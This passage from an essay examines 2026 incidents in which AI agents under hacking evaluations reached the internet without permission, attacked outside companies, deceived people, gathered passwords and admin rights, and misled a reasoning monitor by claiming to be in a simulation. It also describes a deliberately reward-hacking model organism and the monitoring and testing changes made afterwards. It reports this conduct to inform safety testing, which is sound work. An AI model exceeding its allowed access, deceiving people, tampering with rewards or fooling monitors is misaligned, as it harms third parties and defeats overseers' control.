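Critics had also doubted that human checks would work if the person checking did not understand what the model was doing. OpenAI's staff saw signs of the agents' activity but misjudged what they meant. Monitoring software can make a similar mistake. When Anthropic ran a new reasoning monitor over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor treated the incident as having no real stakes because the model had claimed to be in a simulation.

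The objection about consent has also become more serious. GPT-4 lied to one TaskRabbit worker to get a puzzle solved, while a researcher watched. The agent in AISI's test deceived people without anyone at the institute knowing, and its targets stood to lose more than the time spent on a puzzle.

But the critic's phrase "game over" does not describe what happened. The agents attacked companies to get through hacking exercises, and Anthropic says that none of the models in its three July incidents copied itself elsewhere. The dispute about ARC telling GPT-4 to seek power also looks less important now, because nobody told the 2026 agents to do so and some still collected passwords and administrator rights that were useful for the task. The critic was right to say that the access mattered more than the instruction.

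AISI argues that the tests did their job, since it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour. Researchers did learn something important from the tests, but they could probably have learned much of it without live internet access. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated internet and a hacking task with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

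Simulations also have weaknesses. Anthropic designed these tests after real incidents had shown what to look for, and a model can correctly identify its surroundings as fake. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. ARC faced the same difficulty in 2023, but models are now much better at using internet access.

Borelli calls these events "lab leaks". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish too literally. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Borelli's term describes the failure of containment, but Schneier's suits the agents' conduct better than a comparison to a virus does, because the agents were pursuing a task that people had given them.

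### A misaligned model that stayed in the laboratory

No model organism of misalignment is known to have been involved in the incidents, so they are not evidence that such models cause accidents. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals, which made them more willing to carry out the testers' hacking requests, but it was not trying to make them work against the testers.

In response to the incidents, Anthropic built a model organism to test whether rewards for cheating could lead to the kind of behaviour seen that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 real training tasks that models could pass by cheating. The resulting model tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

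Anthropic then tested this model, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, in a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, with another language model simulating the results of every action. The variant attacked the imitation Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating makes such attacks more likely, although OpenAI's model had a different history and faced a much harder task.

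The experiment is close to what critics of OpenAI's 2023 plan had feared, since Anthropic deliberately made a strong model more dangerous. It also shows how a careful team can limit the risk, because the model's attacks had no real targets. But Hubinger and colleagues had argued that an unreleased model could do little harm without a drastic escape, and that reassurance is weaker now. After what OpenAI's agents did, a team working with a similarly capable model can no longer treat such an escape as remote.

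### Tests, training and ordinary use

Christiano compared the risk of an AI takeover from testing GPT-4 with the risk from releasing it. The 2026 incidents were far from a takeover, so they do not refute him. But they make it harder to assume that a test is safer than a release, because the 2026 tests removed protections that customers' versions had. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software could reduce its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

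Released models can cause more harm in total than test runs even if each session is less risky, because they get far more use. Suppose a company makes 100,000 test runs without safeguards, while its customers start a billion sessions with them. If each session is 100 times safer than a test run, ordinary use produces 100 times as many incidents. The totals are equal only if each session is 10,000 times safer. Sessions could easily be that safe, since few customers ask for anything like a cyberattack. Anthropic gives this as a reason to think such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

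Nobody can replace these invented numbers with real ones, because the organisations counted different things. AISI's incidents occurred in about 8 per cent of its runs, and those in Anthropic's first search in about 0.004 per cent, roughly 1,900 times less often. Irregular says fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong. AISI's figure covers runs of a hard challenge with internet access, and most of its 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. Anthropic's figure covers every run in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet.

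No comparable figure exists for ordinary use. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but such activity is easy to miss. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Abandoning dangerous-capability evaluations would not have removed the danger at OpenAI. In May, agents in training runs were already leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. One agent, which needed a protein database file for its task, searched Hugging Face for it using someone's exposed credentials. A company that stopped testing its models for hacking but kept training them to be persistent could have a similar accident, and would know less about what the models could do.

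The Hugging Face test is still hard to justify as a check before release, since OpenAI had no plan to release the main model. The possible benefit was knowledge about future models and the safeguards they would need. That knowledge can be worth having, but OpenAI did not need to run the test with so few safeguards to get it, and outsiders bore part of the harm.

### Changes to testing

OpenAI stopped the hacking evaluation, locked away the main model's weights, and paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a severe alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

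Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. Outside testing has resumed, with new rules for the testers:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and testers check this before each evaluation.
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states what the model may and may not do, so it says "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is none.
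- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes outside those limits.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitors that can block an action before it happens. On 1 October, it published an update on these changes and the remaining work. A few days earlier, it had reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than previous OpenAI models, this time in simulations.

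Much of this advice is old, but the new monitors do what ARC's human overseers did, at a scale no group of people could manage. The monitors also need testing, because Mythos 5's reasoning easily misled one of them.

Outsiders have also gained more access to the companies. METR's investigators worked inside OpenAI, which gave them over a thousand full records of the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR said it had disclosed any important removals. It also admitted that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced how it drafted and edited the report.

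Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR that will last at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, had complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to look for the causes of such behaviour in a model's training and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. These investigations happen after an accident, whereas Christiano had wanted outside oversight of the decision to run a risky experiment.
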